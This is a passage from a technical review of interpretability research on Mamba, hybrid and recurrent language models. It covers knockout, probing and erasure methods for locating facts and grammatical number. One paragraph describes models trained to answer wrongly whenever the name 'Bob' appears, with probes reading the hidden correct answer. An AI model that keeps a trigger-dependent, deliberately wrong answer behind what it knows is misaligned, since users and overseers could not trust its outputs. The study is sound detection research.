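Activation patching shows where a vector can change the answer, but not when a later token receives the information. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) had studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-J with attention knockout, which sets selected attention weights to zero. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject in a group of neighbouring layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60% when those layers were in the middle or upper part of the model. Blocking the relation (the rest of the prompt) in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%.

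Mamba has no attention weights to set to zero, so Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried subtracting one token's contribution from a later token's state-space output. The network could often still use the blocked token because the convolution had already spread its information to the next three tokens. Removing that information exactly is difficult because SiLU comes after the convolution, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the separate SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) met the same obstacle in *LaTIM* when they tried to divide Mamba's output among its input tokens. They could do so only approximately unless they removed SiLU and retrained the network.

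Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blunter method. They replaced a token's $a_t$ with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time, which blocks what the token passes to every later token. On 700 facts, blocking the subject did the most harm in the very early layers, where the network presumably has to combine the parts of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it seems to send information about the entity to later tokens. The latter fits the jump after layer 46 in the patching experiment.

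When they blocked only the subject's last token, the damage was greatest around layers 20 and 21. They suggest that the network must recognise the whole name by then to add what it has learned about the entity. Blocking the relation in the early and middle layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%.

### A state-space update as attention

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, brought the knockout method closer to its original form. They relied on a way of rewriting the state update that Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, had worked out. If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is

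$$m_3 = \bar{A}_3\bar{A}_2\bar{B}_1 c_1 + \bar{A}_3\bar{B}_2 c_2 + \bar{B}_3 c_3$$

Each token contributes one term, which shrinks with every later token. The output at token $i$ is therefore a weighted sum over all the tokens so far, plus the direct term $D c_i$:

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, c_j + D c_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\left(\bar{A}_i \bar{A}_{i-1} \cdots \bar{A}_{j+1}\right)\bar{B}_j$$

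The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output for token $i$, much like an attention weight. An LSTM cannot be rewritten this way, because its gates at each token depend on a hidden state that already mixes the earlier tokens.

Endy and colleagues cut the last token off from the subject by setting $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero wherever $i$ is the last token and $j$ belongs to the subject. They did this for every channel in a window of neighbouring layers, often nine. In a transformer, a token's attention weights must add up to 1, so cutting one increases the others. Mamba's weights have no such constraint, so the remaining ones don't change.

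The cut removes only the direct connection through the recurrent state. Information about the subject can still reach the last token through the tokens in between, or through the convolution if the subject is close enough. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found evidence of such an indirect path in a smaller Mamba, where the convolution in one late layer shifts information about names to the next token.

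Endy and colleagues tested several sizes of Mamba, the larger Falcon-Mamba, GPT-2, and Mamba-2, a simplified successor to Mamba that Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*. They used 672 facts, chosen so that all the models they compared gave the right answer. In every model, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token in the late-intermediate layers made the correct answer much less likely. The same happened in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, both transformers. The patterns also held when each model was tested on its own set of correctly answered facts rather than the shared set.

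In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were about 70% of the way up. For Mamba-2.8b, that is around layer 45, inside the range of 43 to 48 that Sen Sharma and colleagues found with a cruder method of blocking the subject. The two groups disrupted the network in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt in these layers.

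Endy and colleagues found that cutting the last token off from the relation in early layers caused a severe drop only in GPT-2, but Sen Sharma and colleagues had halved the probability of the correct answer in Mamba by blocking the relation in early and middle layers. Both results can be right, because Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the relation's output to all later tokens, which also stops information from reaching the last token indirectly. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", "professionally" comes just before the last token, so the convolution can still carry its information to that token when the connection through the recurrent state is cut.

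### Slow and fast features

Mamba's equations also show how long each channel can remember a token. Endy and colleagues call the channels features and divide them by their learned decay. Between the subject and the last token, a state entry shrinks by the product of all the $\bar{A}$ values in between, which depends only on the total step size:

$$\prod_k \exp(\Delta_k A) = \left(e^{A}\right)^{\sum_k \Delta_k}$$

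Suppose the steps add up to 5. A slow feature that is multiplied by 0.9 for each unit of step keeps $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, of what it stored at the subject. A fast feature that is multiplied by 0.1 keeps only $0.1^5$, or 0.00001. Endy and colleagues call the slow features context-dependent and the fast ones context-independent.

They then cut the connections from the subject to the last token in one group of features at a time. Cutting the slow features alone did nearly as much damage as cutting all of them, and cutting the fast ones did far less. Much of this result is predictable from the arithmetic, because a fast feature retains almost nothing of the subject by the end of the prompt, so cutting it removes a connection that was already close to zero.

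The result narrows down where information about the subject passes through a layer, but it gives no evidence about what the slow features store. The division between slow and fast features is also approximate, because each token's step size can make a slow feature decay quickly or a fast one decay more slowly. Endy and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as correlational.

### Where the vector is and when it moves

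Geva and colleagues distinguish between finding where information is located and finding where it propagates. Activation patching, which addresses location, can show that the vector at "Jordan" in layer 20 is enough to restore the answer "basketball", but that vector might encode the person, the sport or both. Knockout, which addresses propagation, can show that the last token needs a connection to the subject around layer 45, but not what information passes through it. Both studies mostly changed several layers at once, so neither can identify a single layer where the transfer happens. Reading the recurrent state itself requires probes, which researchers have since trained on newer models.

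A part of the model that matters for a task may not be the only part that could perform it. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied how Mamba-2 handles boundary tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. They disabled two sets of 254 heads, which are groups of channels with a shared step size. The sets had only 13 heads in common, yet disabling one harmed the model's predictions about as much as disabling the other, or more. Their experiment did not involve facts, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the slow features, or any other group that passes a knockout test, as the only carrier of the subject.

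Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that any language model that reads from left to right will learn to recall facts at the end of the subject, because it cannot recognise the whole name before then. Results from Mamba and several transformers support this, though the details vary even among transformers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models, early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do.

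The idea also applies only to facts learned in training. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gave two Qwen models a fact in the prompt, such as the name of the user's dog, and then asked for it. In this test of only seven items, copying the vector at "dog" in the question restored none of the answer, while copying the vectors at the name itself restored all of it until the late layers.

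Endy and colleagues found that cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of the original Mamba made the correct answer more likely, a result that still has no explanation. When they cut the connection in one layer at a time, they traced the increase to the last layer. Despite the cut, the token's own information can reach the output there through the residual stream and the direct term $D c_i$. Mamba-2 did not depend on this connection in the same way. The researchers attribute this contrast to differences in architecture but did not identify which one is responsible.

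## Residual stream and recurrent state in current recurrent and hybrid models (2024–2026)

After Mamba reads "the boys near the car", each layer might encode "plural" in two places: the residual stream at "car" and the layer's recurrent state. In an LSTM, the hidden state moves both up to the next layer and forward to the next time step. In Mamba, the residual stream moves only up and the recurrent state moves only forward.

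A probe may therefore not find "plural" in the residual stream at "near" while a layer still has it in its recurrent state. The subject's number returns to the residual stream when a layer reads it from the state, or when the short convolution carries it over from one of the three preceding tokens.

The residual stream and the recurrent state also differ greatly in size. In Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Each layer's recurrent state has 1,536 channels of 16 numbers, or 24,576 in all, according to *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025). *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) calculates that the state in Mamba-2 is 256 times as large as the residual stream. That comes to more than a million numbers per layer in a model with 8 billion parameters. A linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels on a few thousand training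 sentences, so it needs strict controls for memorising. The residual stream is smaller and easier to compare with a transformer's, and most studies have probed only that.

### Predictions, steering and hidden answers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods from transformer research on Mamba, and two of them also on RWKV, another recurrent language model that can process many tokens in parallel during training. One method, the tuned lens, turns the residual stream at any layer into a prediction of the next token:

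$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell\, r^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researchers trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer to bring this prediction close to the model's final one. Predictions improved steadily with depth in both models, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the current input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix for its input vectors and its output.

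With a tuned lens, a researcher could compare the probabilities of "greet" and "greets" at every layer and find where the plural verb becomes the more likely of the two. That would locate where number affects the prediction, which may be well above the layer that first encodes number. Paulo and colleagues did not test agreement.

The second method, steering, adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. The researchers calculated this vector by taking the average residual stream for answers that showed a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracting the average for answers that did not. Steering worked best in the middle layers, but it changed the probability of a behaviour in Mamba by 0.15 at most. They then did the same with the recurrent state. Steering both at once had slightly more effect than steering one, but less than the two separate effects added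 together. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a change to the residual stream already alters the recurrent state. A study that alters one will usually alter the other.

The third experiment, which used only Mamba, trained copies of the model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". The researchers fitted linear probes to the residual stream on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. The logistic regression probe had an area under the curve of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.69 in a similar transformer. The residual stream often contained the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one. Similarly, Lakretz and colleagues had found that the LSTM's long-range units usually kept the subject's number when the network chose the wrong verb. A wrong verb from Mamba would therefore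 be weak evidence that the model had lost the subject's number.

### How many directions a fact needs

Elman found subject number by looking along the directions in which hidden states varied most. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, give a reason to doubt that this would work in current models. They collected about 500,000 residual-stream vectors from Mamba, from transformers of the same size, and from Jamba2, a hybrid of the two. One of their measures starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe the spread along each direction, and computes an entropy:

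$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If four directions have equal spread, $H$ is 2 bits. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, $H$ is 0.24 bits, and the vectors lie almost along a line. The transformers were closer to the second case: one direction accounted for much of the variance. Mamba's vectors were spread more evenly in all but the last layers. In Jamba2, each attention layer made the largest direction more dominant, and the Mamba layers after it gradually reversed this.

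The researchers then tested whether this difference affects how many directions a fact takes up. They trained probes to identify the object of a fact, such as the capital of a country, and limited each probe to $r$ directions by splitting its weights into two smaller matrices:

$$W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the residual stream and $m$ is the number of possible answers. Mamba and the transformers reached similar accuracy for the same $r$. Removing the directions with the most variance also lowered probe accuracy by similar amounts in both, so the transformers' dominant direction had no special role in encoding facts.

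These probes use the vector at the last token of the object. By then the model has processed the answer, so the test measures how it represents a word in context and gives little evidence about recall from the subject. A limit on directions would also provide no evidence about subject number, because a two-label linear probe uses only one direction in any model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz state that they did not examine the recurrent state.

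### How vectors change with depth

A token's vector changes direction much more from layer to layer in Mamba than in a transformer. *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at neighbouring layers. In two transformers, this similarity stayed at about 90% to 100% until a sharp drop near the top. In a 64-layer Mamba-2, it varied between 20% and 40% up to layer 51 and then rose to 80%. In Mamba-2.8B, it fell to zero or below around layers 30 and 41. A probe trained on one layer of these recurrent models is therefore unlikely to work on the next, even if both layers encode the same property.

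The researchers also trained a probe on the last token's residual stream at each layer to find which of several documents or key–value pairs contained the answer to a question.

| Model | Layers | Where the probe was most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo and Pythia (transformers) | 32 | Around layer 10 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 64 | Between layers 4 and 14 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 64 | Around layer 28 or later |

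The two recurrent models have the same number of layers and almost the same number of parameters, yet their best layers are far apart. Knowing that a model is recurrent is evidently not enough to predict which layer will have the most readable information. In both families, accuracy fell towards the top layers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found the same decline on a retrieval task in 18-layer models, including some with Mamba-2 layers.

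Longer texts made the task harder for every model. For Mamba-2.8B, accuracy at the last layer fell from 93.0% with 300 tokens of text to 41.7% with 2,000, while Pythia's fell from 95.9% to 60.9%. These texts are far longer than the gap between most subjects and their verbs, so the results are poor evidence about subject-verb agreement.

### Step sizes and the structure of a sentence

In Mamba, a large step size clears old content from the recurrent state, much as a low forget gate does in an LSTM. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) averaged the step sizes over all channels in each layer of Mamba-130M and compared them with features of the text. In many layers, step sizes were larger at the start of a sentence than later in it. In most layers, they were also larger between words far apart in the syntactic tree.

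In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the neighbouring words farthest apart in a standard syntax tree are "car" and "greet", where the subject phrase ends and the verb phrase begins. They are six edges apart. "Boys" and "near" are four edges apart, and no other neighbouring words are more than three apart. A large step size at "greet" would not harm agreement, because the model has already predicted the verb by the time it reads it, but a large step size at "near" could erase the grammatical number of "boys" from any channel that decays quickly.

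We don't know whether it does so, because an average over channels hides what individual channels do. In the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, an average over all the forget gates would have missed the two units that stored grammatical number over long distances. The step sizes are also only correlated with sentence structure, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not test whether the step sizes help Mamba parse a sentence.

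In the seventeenth and eighteenth layers, step sizes depended less on position within the sentence and more on position within the whole story, and channels tended to decay more slowly. The researchers then stopped one layer at a time from writing to its recurrent state and asked the model to repeat a six-digit number from the beginning of a long text. The model never succeeded without the eighteenth layer's state, even when the text was only 600 tokens long. It also never succeeded without the first layer's state, so a failure may mean that the layer is essential for processing text in general, as Yamamoto and colleagues point out.

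### Probing the recurrent state

The first difficulty in probing a recurrent state is choosing the probe's input. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the 16 numbers in each channel of Mamba-130M's final state. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction for every sentence, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A probe trained on them to separate acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones classified all 1,043 test sentences as acceptable, which gave it a Matthews correlation of 0 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes on the token outputs, after the layer had read from its state, scored about 0.25.

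Wagh and Singh call this a collapse of the representation, but a probe on the same averaged state classified film reviews as positive or negative with 79.0% accuracy, so the state must have contained some information about the sentence. Averaging may have destroyed much of the original information. Mamba reads its state with weights that depend on the current token, so the difference between two numbers in a channel can carry a signal, and averaging them removes it. Subtracting the mean vector before fitting the probe might also have helped, since vectors that point in almost the same direction can still differ consistently in small ways.

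In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) kept every value in the state and compared the state layer by layer with other parts of the model. They studied two versions of Mamba-2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt named a person, listed a long phonebook and then asked for that person's phone number. Because the name came first, the model could in principle store one phone number and ignore the rest, but its accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Placing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

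For the state probes, the researchers replaced phone numbers with 20 professions and tried to read the right profession from the state after the model had processed the entry. The profession was easier to read, and readable from earlier layers, when the entry had the "target" label. The probe read the state before the model had to answer, so the label must have affected what the model stored.

To find the layer at which the model identified the right entry, they next trained probes to separate that entry's last digit from the last digits of the others, first on the residual stream and then on the step sizes. With the label, the probes on the residual stream could do this within one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy kept rising for nearly ten layers. The probes on the step sizes succeeded several layers later still. Some layers were therefore updating their states before their step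 sizes reflected which entry was the right one.

To test whether this delay caused the errors, the researchers copied the step sizes at the ten digits from the labelled run into the unlabelled one. Accuracy rose almost to the labelled level, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the unlabelled level. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. This experiment is stronger evidence than the probes alone, but it used lists of arbitrary numbers.

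The same delay could affect grammatical subjects. An LSTM computes its gates partly from the layer's own previous hidden state, so a layer that has stored "plural" can help preserve it. But Mamba computes its step size from the current token's vector. To take a small step at "car", a layer probably needs lower layers to have marked "car" as part of the phrase that began with "near". If so, subject role should become readable in the residual stream below the layers whose states best preserve subject number. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

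### Where hybrid models recall information

Hybrid models have a third place to keep information, because their attention layers store vectors for every earlier token. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, maps where the answer to a recall question is readable. The researchers trained models with 340 million parameters that differed in where the attention layers were. For each model, they computed

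$$M(\ell, t) = \text{accuracy of a probe on the residual stream at layer } \ell \text{ and token } t$$

and arranged the results in a grid of layers and tokens. Giulianelli and colleagues had similarly probed an LSTM at each layer and word, but their grid included the memory cells and gates.

The position of the attention layers determined whether a hybrid could recall the answer, although hybrids with different positions scored similarly on ordinary language modelling tests. In models that succeeded, the answer appeared abruptly at the last token, within a narrow range of layers. Models with attention throughout did not keep the answer in the residual stream of the tokens in between, but retrieved it when predicting it. Hybrids did the same to varying degrees, depending on where their attention layers were.

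The model may still have access to information that scores low in the middle of such a map. An attention layer can retrieve it from an earlier token, and a recurrent layer may have it in its state. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found a clear case of information held in the recurrent state in Qwen3.5-9B. Their prompts listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Just before the last token, they replaced the recurrent states of the seventeenth to nineteenth layers with those from a prompt about a different key. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases.

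Copying only the residual stream that entered those layers at the last token, and not their states, never had this effect. At that depth, the key acted through the recurrent state, so a map of the residual stream could easily have missed it. The attention layer above used the output of these three layers to select the right pair. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three layers' contribution, that attention layer almost stopped attending to the right pair, but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model did not need their contribution to answer correctly.

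A probe may also succeed at a layer well before the one that matters most for the output. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that in the hybrid Nemotron-H, probes could read an intermediate key from the residual stream ten layers before the one where copying that stream had its largest effect.

### A language model with one layer

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026) describes a recurrent language model with only one layer, so probing can't compare layers to find which one encodes the subject. The model has 130 million parameters and updates a state vector of 2,496 numbers at every token. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.06 on ordinary web text, compared with 16.05 for a 12-layer transformer of the same size. The difference was larger in predicting the last word of a passage from a long context. The single-layer model got 14.6% right and a two-layer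 version 16.0%, while the transformer and a 10-layer recurrent model both got more than 20%.

The model still has two places to probe, the state vector and a matrix memory divided into 15 parts called heads. It writes to and reads from the matrix memory at every token. To measure how long the state vector keeps its content, Wang subtracted each text's average vector from its states and compared states at different distances. The similarity was 0.31 for neighbouring tokens and about zero for tokens 256 apart. Six of the memory heads lost most of their content within three tokens, while the other nine kept it for 5 to 322 tokens.

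This resembles the LSTM's division between units that followed the latest noun and units that kept the subject's number, but the resemblance may be superficial. Wang measured only how fast each head's content decays and did not remove any heads, so we don't know what the slow heads store or whether the model relies on them over long distances. A test with "the boys near the car" would show whether subject number is in the state vector, the slow heads or both.

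### Grammatical subjects in modern recurrent models

Seven literature searches up to December 2026 found no layer-by-layer probe of subject number or subject role in Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM, a 2024 extension of the LSTM. The closest result for ordinary grammar is Wagh and Singh's acceptability test, but it mixes many kinds of error and compares ways of summarising a sentence rather than layers. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* measured which words go missing when a decoder reconstructs a text from Mamba's state. The rates differed between some parts of speech, but they don't measure how often a noun loses its number.

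*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of nested brackets, a task closer to nested clauses. In a transformer, probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first training checkpoint tested. In Mamba, the information became readable one layer after another. Brackets have no grammatical number or meaning, so this is at most a hint that Mamba builds up nested structure gradually with depth.

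Research on agreement has meanwhile continued in transformers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used Linzen and colleagues' sentences to probe all 24 layers of a Pythia model during training, with a control task independent of the true grammatical number. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced agreement across phrases like "near the car" in several Pythia models. The original Mamba models were trained on the same text as Pythia, so either study would be a good starting point for comparing the two model families directly.

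Results on facts cannot fill this gap. The layers where copying "Jordan" has a strong effect depend partly on how the model retrieves "basketball" from its weights, but a probe could read the grammatical number of "boys" from its word vector before the first layer. The factual prompts also have no attractor, so a model can complete them without working out which of two nouns is the subject. Retrieval tasks include competing entries, but the prompt names the one to find, whereas a model has to identify a grammatical subject from the structure of the sentence.

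A probe designed for an LSTM would need changes before it could show where Mamba encodes the subject. If every word is one token, "boys" is three tokens before "car", so Mamba's convolution can carry its grammatical number to "car" without using the recurrent state. Longer phrases alone would not solve this, because each layer's convolution can move information three tokens further, so 24 layers could in principle carry it across 72 tokens. The researcher would have to probe the recurrent states directly, or stop selected layers from writing to them and see whether the verb changes.

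Graichen and colleagues checked 147 probing studies of transformers, and 85% reported recovering syntactic information, so a high score alone would not be surprising. It would be more useful to compare the residual stream and the recurrent state at the same layer and token, on sentences whose two nouns differ in number. If "plural" were readable at "car" only from the state, the layer would be storing it for later. If it were readable from both, the layer might already have read it out of the state for the coming verb, or the residual stream might have received it from an earlier layer.

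## Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads (2020–2026)

If a network needs the subject's number to choose a verb, it should start choosing wrong verbs once a researcher removes the number from its vectors. Removing all of it without damaging anything else is hard. The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove unwanted information, such as gender, from word vectors.

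### Erasing a property one direction at a time

A linear probe with weights $w$ responds only to a vector's component along $w$. Subtracting that component makes the probe useless:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the component has length 2 and $h'$ is $(0.8, -0.6)$, so $w \cdot h'$ is 0. This product is 0 for every vector altered this way, so the probe gives the same answer for every sentence.

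A different probe might still succeed, because other directions can also separate singular from plural. The full method therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project its direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and project out its direction too.
4. Continue until no new probe does better than always giving the most frequent answer.

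Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors with male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "man" and "woman", lowered it only to 80.7%. But the method erases only what a linear probe can read, and a classifier with a hidden layer could still identify the gender in 85.0% of cases after all 35 rounds.

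### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) put the altered vectors back into the model and measured how its predictions changed. They studied BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the final layer, in a test where BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most frequent label), % | Directions removed | Words correct before, % | After random removal, % | After erasure, % |
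|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Part of speech was also easy to read, and erasing it harmed predictions far more than removing random directions did. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the harm from erasure, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

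For grammatical relations, the method had to remove nearly the whole vector, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This fully made up for erasing part of speech but not for erasing grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information as well.

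They then erased properties from one layer at a time. When the word BERT had to predict was masked, erasing part of speech harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

### Subject number in BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, using the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. A linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly from every layer of BERT. But erasing number at the subject made BERT choose wrong verbs only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position did so only after layer 9. In the top layers, BERT's choice of verb therefore no longer depended on the number still readable at the subject.

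BERT also encoded number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from the subject, or the noun directions from the verb's position, had no effect. A probe trained on one kind of word can therefore miss the directions that matter for another. In the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, the encoding of number also changes between the subject and the words after it, so an erasure fitted at "boys" might remove little at "car".

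To see how the subject's number reached the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they blocked it only from the verb's position and by up to 40 points when they blocked it from every token, with the largest drop when they did this in layers 2 to 8. Much of the information must therefore have passed through other words in the sentence, as all of it must in an LSTM.

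### What survives when a researcher removes one direction

Many researchers remove only the probe's own direction. They take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Yuhang Jiang tested this practice in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which replaces an earlier version titled *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*.

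Jiang trained LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba, Mamba-2 and transformers, each with four layers of 128 units, on three tasks. In the parity task, the network reads zeros and ones and outputs, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three items, and the network outputs which of the six orders results. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are currently open.

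After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, accuracy was 100% before and after. In the fourth layer of the parity Mamba, it was 98.7% before and 98.8% after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's, so removing the direction had left the information in place.

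For example, suppose a vector with two entries contains the subject's number twice, as $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the probe uses only the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the number perfectly from the second entry. The network starts making errors if later layers use the first entry, but its behavior doesn't change if they use the second.

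With exact copies like these, a probe could also weight both entries equally, and one projection would then remove everything. In real vectors, some entries are noisier than others, and a probe gives the noisier ones less weight. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average plural vector and the average singular one, and let $w$ have length 1. The difference left after the projection is

$$\delta' = \delta - (w \cdot \delta)\, w$$

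The remaining distance between the averages is zero only if $w$ points exactly along $\delta$. In an invented example with $\delta = (2, 2)$ and $w = (0.96, 0.28)$, about 48% of the original distance remains, and a new probe can use it.

Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one can show whether the network needs the property. However, a large drop is more informative than a drop of zero, which shows very little. Removing random directions with a similar amount of variance had almost no effect, so a large drop does show that the network depends on the direction the probe found.

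### Full erasure in recurrent networks

Jiang then ran the full iterative method, removing up to 100 directions from the first layer where the property became readable. To compare tasks with different numbers of possible answers, *Refit the Probe* reports the relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 99% to 60% on a task with two answers is a relative drop of 0.39 / 0.49, or about 80%. The table gives the relative drop in percent, followed in brackets by the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Results for the bracket task are for 32 directions, because removing 100 random directions out of 128 was already very damaging there.

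| Network | Parity | Permutations | Brackets, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.5 (0.0) | 92.5 (0.0) | 57.1 (28.1) |
| GRU | 77.9 (2.4) | 85.3 (2.8) | 72.6 (14.0) |
| Mamba | 46.4 (0.0) | 97.4 (1.0) | 56.4 (3.2) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2 (0.0) | 98.1 (2.1) | 67.2 (1.0) |
| Transformer | 94.5 (0.1) | 96.8 (3.9) | 82.9 (3.8) |

Removing a single direction lowered performance on parity and permutations by no more than 4.9%. From that test alone, the networks would have seemed not to use information they clearly depend on.

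The erasure was least complete in the LSTMs. After 100 rounds, a new probe could still read parity from them with 85.9% accuracy (chance is 50%). Jiang's objection to removing one direction therefore applies in part to this result. Even so, the LSTMs lost nearly all their accuracy, and removing 100 random directions did not reduce it, so they must have relied on the directions that the probes found.

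Mamba's results on parity vary widely between training runs, which the average does not show. In one run, the method needed only 23 directions to reduce a new probe's accuracy to chance, yet the network still solved the task. The paper does not explain how the network did this.

Two pretrained models gave similar results after further training on the parity task. Erasing the property reduced accuracy above chance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while removing random directions reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. Erasure was limited to 256 directions in vectors with 768 entries, which was usually too few to erase the property fully, so complete erasure could have reduced accuracy further.

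The networks probably need the property in these tasks, because it is the answer they have to output. In most of the parity and permutation networks, it also first became readable in the last layer, just before the output. A language model, by contrast, needs the subject's number for only some of its predictions. Jiang also altered only the residual stream after each layer, even in the LSTMs, which had residual connections. Jiang did not alter the memory cells or recurrent states, so the results do not show what they hold.

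### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

In the pretrained models, Jiang compared the layer where a probe was most accurate with the layer where removing the probe's single direction hurt performance the most. These are the results for the bracket task.

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative drop there, % | Most fragile layer | Relative drop there, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers | Twelfth | 18.6 | Eighth | 30.2 |
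| Pythia-410M, 24 layers | Twenty-third | 3.8 | Tenth | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M, 24 layers | Twenty-fourth | 0.7 | Twentieth | 46.3 |

Testing only Mamba's most readable layer would have suggested that the direction hardly mattered. But the gap between readability and fragility did not appear on every task. On parity, readability and fragility both peaked in the last layer of Pythia-160M, and no layer of Mamba was clearly fragile. The drops also varied greatly between training runs. Removing one direction does not erase the property, so the table shows where each model is sensitive to that direction, which may not be where it most relies on the information. The BERT experiments are better evidence of a gap between where a property is readable and where the model relies on it, because they used full erasure at each layer.

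When probes reach 100% accuracy in several layers, the choice of "most readable layer" is arbitrary. In Jiang's four-layer Mamba, probes for brackets reached 100% in both the third and fourth layers, and which layer ranked first depended on the training run. Removing the direction the probe reads lowered performance by 12% to 14% in the third layer but did not lower it in the fourth. Averaging these figures would make a difference between layers look like a difference between networks.

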